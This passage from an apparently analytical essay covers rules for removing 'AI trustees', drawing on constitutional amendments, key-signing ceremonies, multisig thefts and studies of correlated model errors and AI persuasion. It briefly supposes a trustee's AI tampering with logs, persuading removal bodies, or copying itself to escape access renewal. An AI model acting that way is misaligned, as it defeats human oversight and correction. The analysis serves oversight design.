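The same routes could help contain a bad trustee who cannot be removed. But they work only if the people running the AI system obey courts and legislatures instead of the trustee. They also take time. Katz, in *Why Write?*, sees a democratic drawback in constitutional change that avoids the formal process. If judges quietly narrow a trustee's powers, for example, nobody has to vote on whether the trustee deserved it.

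### Changing the rule before using it

Before the US Constitution, the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to an amendment, and Rhode Island did not even send delegates to the convention of 1787. The delegates avoided the unanimity rule by writing a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it.

Many people are glad they did, so breaking a rule of this kind is not always a disaster. But anyone who wants to remove a good AI trustee could use the same method. Suppose the rule in the three-body example is part of a treaty that two-thirds of the states, or 129, can amend by themselves. Those states could delete the requirement that the other two bodies agree, and then dismiss the trustee. Forcing a removal would take 129 votes instead of 225, and no judge or citizen would have a say.

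An attacker who cannot change the rule may be able to change the membership of the bodies. The US Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court justices, so Congress can change the number by ordinary law. In 1937 Roosevelt asked for up to six more justices after the court had struck down much of his programme. Congress refused, but the proposal needed only simple majorities in both houses, far less than a constitutional amendment would have required.

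Suppose a simple majority of the assembly, 97 states, can add judges to the nine-member panel. If they add 18, the panel has 27 members and its two-thirds threshold is 18, so the new judges can give the panel's consent without any of the original nine. Protecting a bad trustee takes only five new judges, because the panel then has 14 members and removal needs ten votes, one more than the original judges have.

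Any change to the removal rule, or to a body's size or how its members are chosen, should therefore need at least the same consents as a removal. The rule should also specify who interprets it and how to count absences and vacancies.

Article V protects the make-up of the Senate more strongly than the rest of the Constitution. No state can lose its equal vote there without its consent, according to the text in Constitutional Law Reporter's *United States Constitution*. This protection may have a loophole, because the clause does not expressly protect itself. In theory, the states could repeal it by an ordinary amendment and then change the Senate by another. Legal uncertainty of this kind is common. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in American history. A clause that protects the removal rule for AI trustees should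 therefore state that it also protects itself.

But such protection also preserves mistakes. California has about 68 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, and the five permanent members of the Security Council can block any amendment to the UN Charter that would end their vetoes. If the designers of a removal rule require the wrong body's consent, that body could refuse every proposal to end that requirement.

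One compromise is to let the bodies change the rule but delay the effect. The Twenty-seventh Amendment delays changes to the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. A change to a removal rule could likewise apply only to trustees appointed later, so that nobody could rewrite the rule to dismiss or save a sitting trustee. The drawback is that fixing a defect in the rule would not help remove a bad trustee whom the defect already keeps in office.

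### Amending a rule is different from judging a person

A designer cannot use Tsebelis's figures on how often constitutions change to estimate how often several bodies would agree that a trustee had behaved badly. An amendment changes a rule for everyone, and people can reasonably disagree about it because their values differ. Removal depends on what one trustee did, so the bodies need evidence and the trustee needs a chance to answer. Supporters of an amendment can also soften its wording to win more votes, but the bodies have no similar compromise when they decide whether to remove a trustee.

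Delay can also do less harm in amending a constitution than in removing a bad trustee, who stays in office after surviving a removal vote. Congress proposed the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789 and the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992, but legislatures could still pass ordinary laws on most subjects in the meantime, including laws on their own pay.

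## What has multi-signature custody shown about shared keys?

A constitution relies on officials to count the consents and act on the result, but software can do both automatically. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to lock something so that any k of n people can open it, and organisations now use such locks to guard cryptocurrency, election results and the internet's address system. Several of these locks have failed publicly, either by letting thieves in or by shutting the owners out.

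### How to split a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. They need so many because each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock.

Shamir's solution uses a line instead of locks. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The first person gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 11. The second gets the height at x = 2, which is 15, and the third gets the height at x = 3, which is 19. Two points determine a line, so any two people can trace it back to x = 0 and find the 7. One person alone learns very little, because a line of any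 slope can pass through a single point.

But that person does learn something. If everyone knows that the dealer used whole numbers, the second person can work out that the secret is odd, because 15 minus twice any whole number is odd. Shamir prevented this by using remainders. The dealer divides each piece by a prime number, say 13, and hands out only the remainder: 11, 2 and 6. For each of the 13 possible secrets from 0 to 12, exactly one slope would have given the second person a 2, so all 13 remain equally likely. Two people can still find the secret. The first two subtract 11 from 2 to get −9, add 13 to get the slope of 4, and subtract that from 11 to get 7. If the threshold is three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

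Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". For guarding keys, he favoured requiring a bare majority of an odd number of pieces, such as three of five. The key can then be recovered if any two pieces are lost, and a thief who steals any two cannot rebuild it. The same threshold suits the removal of AI trustees if the designer fears forced and blocked removals equally.

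He also showed that some people can hold more pieces than others. If signing a company's cheques takes three pieces, the president could hold three and sign alone, while each vice-president holds two and each other executive one. A removal rule could give some bodies more weight in the same way, but a body with enough weight to reach the threshold could remove a trustee without the others' agreement.

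### Wallets and joint signatures

Secret sharing is vulnerable when the pieces are combined, because whoever controls the machine that rebuilds the secret could copy it. Shamir's cheque-signing machine was supposed to destroy its copy after each use, but its users would have to trust that it did.

A multi-signature wallet avoids the problem because each holder has a complete key and signs separately, and the wallet's code counts the signatures. In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of one key to compute part of a signature. Enough parts combine into a single ordinary signature without anyone ever assembling the key.

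| Method | What each holder has | Does the full key ever exist in one place during use? | Can outsiders see who consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | A piece of one secret | Yes | Not from the result |
| Multi-signature wallet | A complete key | There is no single full key | Usually |
| Threshold signature | A share of one key | No | Usually not |

A removal rule that publishes each body's decision resembles a multi-signature wallet. If officials announced only that enough bodies had agreed, the rule would be more like a threshold signature, with the same advantages and drawbacks as a secret ballot.

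### The keys to the internet's root

Computers look up web addresses through the domain name system. Digital signatures let them check that nobody has forged the answer, and those signatures all trace back to one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, guards this key at two secure sites, in California and Virginia. *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the record kept by ICANN's operating arm, IANA, lists 61 ceremonies between June 2010 and April 2026, usually four a year. The Register (2020) describes a small group who are locked in for two to three hours while they sign.

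Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven outside key-holders must take part before anyone can activate the device that stores the root key. Each site has its own seven key-holders, and another seven people hold pieces for use in an emergency. None of them may be affiliated with ICANN, its operating arm or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists these 21 people under 17 countries and names 12 more as backups. But IANA invites people to fill the posts, so the key-holders depend on the organisation they watch for their appointment.

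Each of the 14 people who attend ceremonies has a physical key to a deposit box inside the operator's own safe, rather than a piece of the root key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). The box contains the holder's credentials and opens only with a second key, which a staff member keeps. The key-holders therefore cannot use the root key without the staff, and in normal times the staff also need the key-holders. Every holder's smartcard has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the cards and the people in the room. The device that holds the root key can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a key-holder's account of the work.

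If the devices failed, staff could restore the root key from encrypted backups. They would need five of the seven recovery holders to decrypt the backups. The holders keep their pieces of the decryption key in bank deposit boxes or similar places and must prove once a year that they still have them. IANA must also keep written procedures for the permanent loss of two to four pieces, and for the loss of more than four.

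The system allows for people leaving, and 17 of the 21 posts have changed hands since 2010. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held a recovery piece until he died in 2021, and his successor took over in 2022. While the post was empty, the other six holders could still have supplied the five pieces needed.

ICANN replaces the root key itself even more cautiously. It generated a new key in April 2024 but did not begin signing with it until October 11, 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the change went as planned, though ICANN was investigating reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN can reverse the change until it revokes the old key, which it plans to do in January 2027. A removal rule could similarly let a key-holding body keep its key until its replacement has shown it can act.

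### When the key-holders could not travel

The ceremonies have run into trouble twice in recent years, both times in early 2020. In February, one day before a ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance found a faulty mechanism in a safe. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) noted that a complete replica site was available in Virginia. Staff did not need it. They opened the safe that weekend, as Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), and held the ceremony four days late.

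The pandemic was a harder problem. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options for April, in order of preference: hold a normal ceremony, use only the three key-holders who lived in the United States, use only ICANN staff, or stop signing the root zone. The last option risked widespread outages, and if ICANN did nothing, computers that check the signatures would start rejecting addresses in July.

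ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the key-holders' security items went to separate staff members near Los Angeles. Seven people worked in the secure room while the key-holders took part by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so nobody would need to meet again that year.

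When ICANN proposed using the credentials without their holders, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the model. Kim Davies (2020), who runs the ceremonies, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence did not depend only on the key-holders, because anyone could watch the proceedings and an outside firm audited them. ICANN's decision was sensible given the alternative, but it showed that the three-of-seven rule is a practice the operator can suspend, not a mathematical barrier. If a removal rule for AI trustees has an emergency exception, whoever can declare the emergency may be able to remove a trustee without the agreement of the independent bodies.

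Unlike the bodies in a multi-body removal rule, the root key-holders are also individuals who come to one operator's premises. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an early proposal for signing the root, would have shared the job among several separate organisations, each holding a fragment of the key. That would have been a closer model for AI trustees, whose key-holders would be institutions.

### When too many keys fall together

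In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which moved assets in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of them. A separate organisation held a fifth, but it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended within weeks, but nobody cancelled the access, so the thieves got all five signatures by breaking into one company. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

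The money was supposed to be protected by five separate approvals, but its safety depended on one company's security because of a favour that everyone had forgotten. ICANN took a similar risk in 2020 when it moved the key-holders' items to its staff, although it divided them among several employees. If one removal body lets another act for it, the permission should expire automatically.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The transfer needed three people to sign it, and all three did because their screens showed a routine payment. The hackers had tampered with the software the signers used to view and approve transactions. Nobody had stolen the signers' keys, and requiring more signatures would not have helped if the extra signers had trusted the same display.

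The root-key ceremonies guard against this kind of deception. Before signing, IANA's staff compute a fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. They then use a separate channel, such as a phone call, to confirm the fingerprint with the organisation that sent the document, so an attacker would have to falsify both the document and the confirmation.

A fingerprint can prove that a file is unaltered, but not that an accusation is true. If states, judges and citizens all based their votes on one investigator's summary, they would be in much the same position as Bybit's signers. The danger could be greater with an AI trustee, which might control the logs that the investigator relies on. Each body would need its own way to check the main facts. For example, the judges might question witnesses, and the states might commission separate tests of the AI.

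The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for both thefts. Governments do attack k-of-n systems when enough is at stake, and control of an advanced AI system could be worth far more than $1.5 billion.

### When the keys cannot be used

In November 2017, a user apparently accidentally disabled code that several hundred multi-signature wallets shared. The wallets used software from a company called Parity and held more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million at the time. Their owners still had all their keys, but even unanimous agreement could not move the money because no working code remained to act on their signatures. Proposals to rescue the funds by changing the rules of the Ethereum network failed.

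Several removal bodies could likewise depend on something they share. Suppose a single secretariat convenes the assembly, the judges and the citizens' panel, checks who may vote and certifies the results. If it lost its funding or refused to act, three willing bodies might have no valid way to remove anyone. Each body should be able to convene itself, and the rule should name a second office that can certify the outcome.

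The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's experts on cryptographic keys, had a simpler accident in 2025. Its members voted online for three directors and four officers from October 17 to November 16, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Three election trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

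One of the key holders, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key. The association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake." Nobody could recover the result, so the association declared the election void and ran it again from November 21 to December 20. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the new threshold was two of three.

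A rule with no spare key can look sound for years before someone loses a key, and the old rule had not caused a disaster straight away. The association had used the same voting system, Helios, every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting.

Outsiders could at least see the cause of the failure on Helios's public page, which showed that two officials had uploaded their parts and one had not. A public record of which removal bodies had met, voted or failed to convene would similarly let outsiders tell a refusal from a breakdown.

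### Spare keys, replacements and rehearsals

heise online's *WTF* described the change to two of three as a slight weakening of the association's security. The earlier binomial formula shows how much each side of the trade is worth. Suppose each official has a 1% chance of losing a key. Requiring all three then fails about 3% of the time, and requiring two fails about 0.03% of the time. But if each official also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough of them could collude rises from one in a million to about one in 3,400.

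After the theft, Ronin's operators instead raised the threshold from five of nine to eight of nine. Each organisation's change protected it against the failure it had just suffered but made the opposite failure easier.

| Threshold | Example | Lost keys it can survive | Corrupt holders it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | IACR before the failure | 0 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | IACR afterwards | 1 | 1 |
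| 3 of 5 | Shamir's bare majority | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 7 | Root key, normal use | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | Root key, recovery | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 9 | Ronin before the theft | 4 | 4 |
| 8 of 9 | Ronin afterwards | 1 | 7 |

The last column assumes the corrupt holders want to use the key. If they want to stop others from using it, their keys count as lost. The association could have kept its protection against two colluding officials and still survived a lost key by appointing a fourth or fifth official and requiring three. Adding spare keys is often better than changing the threshold, provided the new holders are as trustworthy as the old ones.

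If all three bodies must agree to a removal, none can stand in for another, so each needs its own alternates. The judges could name substitutes, and the citizens' panel could keep a reserve list. It helps to choose these people before any dispute begins. When Yung resigned after losing his key, the IACR replaced him with Michel Abdalla, who was its president at the time, and the presidency was one of the posts up for election (IACR, 2025). Abdalla could not decrypt anything alone, but an organisation that needs a new key-holder within days may have few outsiders to choose from.

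Replacing a holder also means cancelling the old key. Shamir pointed out that a departing executive's piece is gone only if no one, including that executive, can reach it. His method lets the dealer issue new pieces of the same secret, so a thief cannot combine an old piece with new ones. Each time its membership changes, an institution can do something similar by publishing who may vote and who may certify a vote.

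ICANN's quarterly ceremonies serve as rehearsals, but removal bodies might go decades without a case, and a fault could go unnoticed throughout. They could adopt a yearly check like the one IANA's recovery holders undergo. Each body would show that it has enough members in office, that it can meet at short notice and that others can verify its decision. This check would have exposed the three empty seats on South Korea's Constitutional Court well before a president's removal depended on them. It would not show whether members would dare to vote against a powerful trustee.

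### What a key cannot do

A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. Bybit's three signatures were all valid, although the signers misunderstood what they were approving. Custody failures are therefore good evidence about lost keys, stolen keys and false displays, but they offer little evidence of how well judges or citizens would assess a trustee's conduct. The root key-holders also have an easier task than a removal body, because they perform a routine operation that almost everyone wants to succeed and none of them gains by blocking it.

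Institutions can recover from losses and mistakes more easily than cryptographic systems can. A lost private key may be gone forever, but a court that loses a judge can appoint another, and an assembly that votes badly can vote again.

A vote to remove an AI trustee is harder to enforce than a multi-signature payment. Once a wallet has enough signatures, its code moves the money and nobody can refuse. When several bodies vote to remove an AI trustee, people still have to change the passwords, instruct the staff and take back control of the computers, and the trustee may refuse to leave.

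Software could close part of this gap by automatically ending the trustee's access to the AI system once enough bodies had signed. But a mistaken or fraudulent removal would then take effect as quickly as the transfer from Bybit, with no time for anyone to object.

The root key's signatures are valid for at most 21 days, so people must keep making new ones for the system to work. A trustee's access could likewise lapse unless at least one of the three bodies renewed it. Removal would still require all three bodies, as under the all-three rule, but a body's absence or deadlock would now count against the trustee. In the three-body example, with the same internal thresholds for renewal, it would take 130 votes or absences to force out a good trustee, compared with 225 votes under the original rule. Keeping a bad trustee in office would take at least six judges voting for renewal, whereas four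 absent judges were enough under the original rule. No AI developer is known to have tried this, and it would fail if the trustee could copy the model to computers that did not check for renewal.

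## When are the bodies independent in fact?

In the Bybit and Ronin thefts, the number of keys made the money look safer than it was. The earlier calculations for AI trustees could mislead in the same way, because they assume the states, judges and citizens make mistakes independently.

### What a common cause does to the odds

A common cause is one influence that moves several bodies the same way at once, such as a forged report that all of them believe. Suppose that with probability 0.2 a common cause makes all the bodies act as one, with the error rates of a single body. The rest of the time they decide independently. If λ is the probability of the common cause, x is the rule's error rate when the bodies are independent, and e is the error rate of one body, the overall error rate is

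P = (1 − λ)x + λe.

For wrongful removal under the all-three rule, this gives 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.021.

| Rule | Wrongful removal, independent | Wrongful removal, common cause | Failed removal, independent | Failed removal, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.216 | 0.233 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.726 |

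Under the all-three rule, a one-in-five chance of a common cause makes wrongful removal about 21 times as likely, but failed removal only about a tenth less likely. Wrongful removal requires all three bodies to make the same mistake, which is rare when they err independently and much less rare when a common cause can mislead them all. Even a 1% chance of a common cause would double the rate of wrongful removal. Failed removal takes only one refusal, and four times out of five there are still three separate bodies that might refuse.

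The common cause doesn't change which rule is better, because both three-body rules give the same result when the bodies act as one. If a challenged trustee is as likely to be good as bad, requiring all three bodies to agree is still justified only if wrongly removing a good trustee does more than 16 times as much harm as failing to remove a bad one.

Engineers who design backup systems have the same problem. In their beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error. If three pumps each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, they fail together about once in a thousand, and a fourth identical pump barely helps. In the example with the removal bodies, where β is 0.2, requiring five bodies to agree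 instead of three has almost no effect on wrongful removal but makes failed removal considerably more common.

These figures assume that the linked bodies still try to judge the trustee honestly. If the common cause is a hostile government that always gets the result it wants, wrongful removal under the all-three rule rises to 0.201. If the common cause is the trustee's own influence, failed removal rises to 0.726 instead of falling.

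Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, if its members decide independently and each is right more often than not. Political theorists have studied correlated votes since the 1980s. According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the result for very large groups still holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. This offers little assurance when the voters are three institutions, because three is far too few for their errors to cancel out.

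Pivato also describes two results that are more useful to a designer. Franz Dietrich and Christian List found in 2004 that voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources can be no more reliable than those sources, however many voters there are. If all 352 members of the three bodies relied on one investigator's report, they would be about as reliable as that investigator. Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 that when voters fall into like-minded groups, an indirect vote by groups can be more reliable than a direct one. That is a reason to count consents by body, but only if members' votes are linked within each body and not between bodies.

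Bodies that are kept apart may still not be independent, because a common cause can affect all their decisions. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated because they heard the same witness or share the same assumptions.

### Separate branches, same party

The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made a related argument about politics in a 2006 article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*. The traditional view, which goes back to Madison, is that legislators check the president to protect their own institution's power. Levinson and Pildes replied that politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their institution. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises their view as being that the central dynamic of government is competition between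 parties rather than between branches. Separate branches therefore check each other mainly when different parties hold them.

Some members of Yoon's and Trump's own parties voted against them, so party loyalty is not absolute. *Separation of Powers?* (The Constitutionalist, 2021) accepts that many apparent checks between branches are really checks between parties, but regards it as a breakdown when members of Congress stop defending Congress itself. This view of how politicians should behave is compatible with Levinson and Pildes's account of how they usually do behave, and a designer should plan for the usual behaviour.

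The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, extends the argument beyond the United States to all forms of government. He adds that the voting system matters because it shapes which parties win and by how much. Hungary shows both effects.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. With that majority it could amend the constitution and choose the president and the judges of the Constitutional Court, which it enlarged from 11 members to 15. The parliament, the presidency and the court remained separate institutions, but one party had filled all three. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) describes the years to 2026 as a "comprehensive destruction of institutional checks and balances". The same people also moved between the institutions. Tamás Sulyok was president of the Constitutional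 Court before Fidesz lawmakers elected him president of Hungary, and Péter Polt was chief prosecutor before he led the court.

On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won its own two-thirds majority. It took 70% of the seats with 54% of the votes, according to Sadurski, just as Fidesz had taken 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the votes in 2022. A two-thirds threshold inside one body was therefore much weaker protection than it appeared, because a party could meet it with the support of little more than half the voters.

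After the election, different parties controlled the parliament and the presidency, which is when Levinson and Pildes would expect one to check the other. Hungary's constitution also required both a two-thirds vote in parliament and then a ruling by the Constitutional Court to impeach a president. Magyar had the votes in parliament, but Fidesz had chosen the court's judges.

His government instead used the amendment procedure, which let one chamber rewrite the removal rule without the court's consent. In June it published a draft amendment to remove Sulyok and replace Constitutional Court judges through an age limit (Serdült, *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány*, 2026). Parliament passed an amendment on July 13, and Magyar threatened to begin impeachment if Sulyok did not sign it (Kurier, *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*, 2026). Sulyok signed, saying the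 law left him no choice, and stepped down within a week (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

People who want Hungary's checks and balances restored disagree about whether dismissing Sulyok and Polt was a good way to do it. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals "perilous but necessary". Leaving them in office would have preserved appointments made by a party that had dismantled those checks, but removing them showed the next two-thirds majority how to do the same.

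A bloc of governments could control two of the bodies that oversee an AI trustee if it dominated the assembly of states and the assembly chose the judges, even though no single party could win a worldwide election and fill every body. Suppose the assembly and the judges always vote alike. Under the two-of-three rule, they then decide every case regardless of how the citizens vote, so the error rates are those of a single body, 0.1 for wrongful removal and 0.3 for failed removal. Under the all-three rule, removal still requires the citizens' agreement, so the rate of wrongful removal is 0.01 and the rate of failed removal is 0.51. A two-of-three rule is therefore especially vulnerable to a link between two bodies.

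### Links to look for

A shared appointer is only one way of linking the bodies.

| Link | How it could move several bodies | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointers | One majority or bloc chooses members of two bodies | Whether anyone can fill seats in more than one body |
| Funders | A government or company threatens several budgets | Who can withhold money while a case is open |
| Information | Every body relies on one investigation or one set of logs | Whether each can call witnesses and order its own tests |
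| Fear of the same state | A powerful country threatens governments, judges and citizens alike | How many members depend on it for trade, aid or safety |
| The trustee | The trustee offers or withholds jobs, data or access to the AI | What each body would lose by voting for removal |

Bodies can be linked in several ways at once. Anthropic's founders and employees, who together may be able to overrule its trust, work for the same company and often own its stock.

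A shared fear of one state could be especially hard to design around. The bodies could have separate budgets and appointers and still all fear the same government's sanctions or intelligence services. Adding a fourth body would help only if that government had less power over it.

### Advice from the same models

AI could also make bodies less independent, even if they share no appointer, funder or investigator. Their members might ask AI systems to summarise thousands of pages of evidence or explain a technical failure, and those systems might make the same mistakes. No experiment has studied this in a vote to remove a trustee, but several have tested whether different models make the same mistakes.

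*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better AI could therefore make the bodies' advice more accurate while making the remaining mistakes more alike.

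Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. To express how much independent information a panel contains, Kohli used the formula

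effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as much, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and the same people supplied the correct answers.

Newer models were no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so three models from three companies count as only about 1.4 independent votes.

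In the example with a common cause, the correlation between any two bodies' errors equals the probability of the common cause, 0.2. If relying on these models raised the correlation to 0.56, the probability of wrongful removal under the all-three rule would be 0.056 and that of failed removal 0.457. Compared with a single body, requiring three consents would then reduce the risk of wrongful removal by less than half and make failed removal about one and a half times as likely. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the bodies take on the models' errors in full.

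People may not judge independently of AI models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. He then looked at 179 questions that human forecasters on Metaculus answered both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for everyone moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Citizens facing an unfamiliar technical dispute might defer more.

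Using different kinds of model makes a panel of AI advisers more independent, but the most independent panel is not always the most accurate, as is also true of people. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five smaller open ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

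### Persuasion by a system the trustee controls

A trustee who controls an AI system could also use it to argue for staying in office. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with British adults, gives some idea of how strong such arguments can be. Talking to an AI moved participants' political views 41–52% more than reading a message it had written, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

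Persuasion can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while others discussed something neutral. The persuasive conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a trustee's AI might do more to strengthen the resolve of sympathetic members than to convert hostile ones. Under the all-three rule, a few determined sympathisers in one body can be enough to block a removal.

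These were paid participants who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, some of the assistants quietly argued against their users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

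Hidden persuasion failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A removal body would not have this protection, because its members would discuss the trustee for days, and anyone who asked an AI about the case would raise the subject themselves.

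Suppose 98 of the 150 citizens would vote for removal, eight more than the threshold. A shift of one percentage point would take away one or two of those votes, too few to change the result, while a shift of 21 points would take away about 32 and keep the trustee in office. The larger figure probably overstates the danger, because a real panel would also hear from the other side and the experiment concerned a policy on which many Americans have no firm view. Nobody has run such an experiment on judges or diplomats.

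### Testing for independence

Before setting up the bodies, a designer can look for the smallest group of people who could influence enough of the bodies to decide a case. In Hungary after 2010, that group was one party's members of parliament. The search requires no statistics, and it should consider anyone who can amend the removal rule.

Designers can test the AI advisers more precisely. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. For removal bodies, the examples could be past safety incidents whose causes investigators later established. Designers can also check whether hard questions alone explain the shared errors. Kohli did this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty 10,000 times, which gave an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data.

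He advises caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of judges, which is too lenient for this purpose. Three bodies with a correlation of 0.2 have 2.1 effective votes, well above the threshold of 1.5, yet the common cause has made wrongful removal about 21 times as likely under the all-three rule. Where safety depends on all the bodies rarely being wrong together, a designer should estimate directly how often that would happen.

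Organisers could test the bodies in a rehearsal by putting a false document into the evidence for an invented case and counting how many bodies noticed. If all three accepted it, the organisers would have found a common cause of error without needing hundreds of cases.

Once the bodies are working, their votes provide some evidence of whether they are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses the term "dissent deficit" for disagreement that is rarer than independence would predict, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy. With the error rates used here, three independent bodies would split over a good trustee 27% of the time, and a common cause with probability 0.2 would reduce this to about 22%. A standard statistical test would need around 400 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting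 the difference. Removal bodies will never hold that many votes, so the method suits their AI advisers better.

A vote against a body's own appointer or funder is better evidence of independence than a long run of routine disagreements. For example, two of the eight judges who removed President Park of South Korea were her own appointees. The bodies should repeat the check for links whenever a government changes or a funder withdraws, and keep a record of which AI systems their members consult. If two bodies rely on the same model in a removal case, they could ask people with no access to it to review the main findings before either votes.

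## What could states, judges and citizens' panels each contribute?

Bodies that differ enough to be independent will also be good at different things. Nine judges can question a witness for three days, which an assembly of 193 governments can hardly do. Unlike judges and citizens, governments can send police to a data centre. Anyone designing a removal rule for AI trustees therefore has to decide which body does what, as well as how to count the votes.

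Removing an AI trustee requires starting a case, finding out what the trustee did, deciding whether it was serious enough to justify removal, and consenting on the public's behalf. A rule can give all these tasks to every body, or give each body only the task that suits it.

### One treaty, four ways to remove someone

The International Criminal Court's founding treaty allows any of its senior officials to be removed on the same grounds of serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job. But Article 46, in *Composition and Administration of the Court*, divides the decision in four ways, depending on the official's post.

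| Official | Who must recommend removal first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Two-thirds of the other judges | Two-thirds of the member states |
| Prosecutor | Nobody | More than half of the member states |
| Deputy Prosecutor | The Prosecutor | More than half of the member states |
| Registrar (chief administrator) | Nobody | More than half of the judges |

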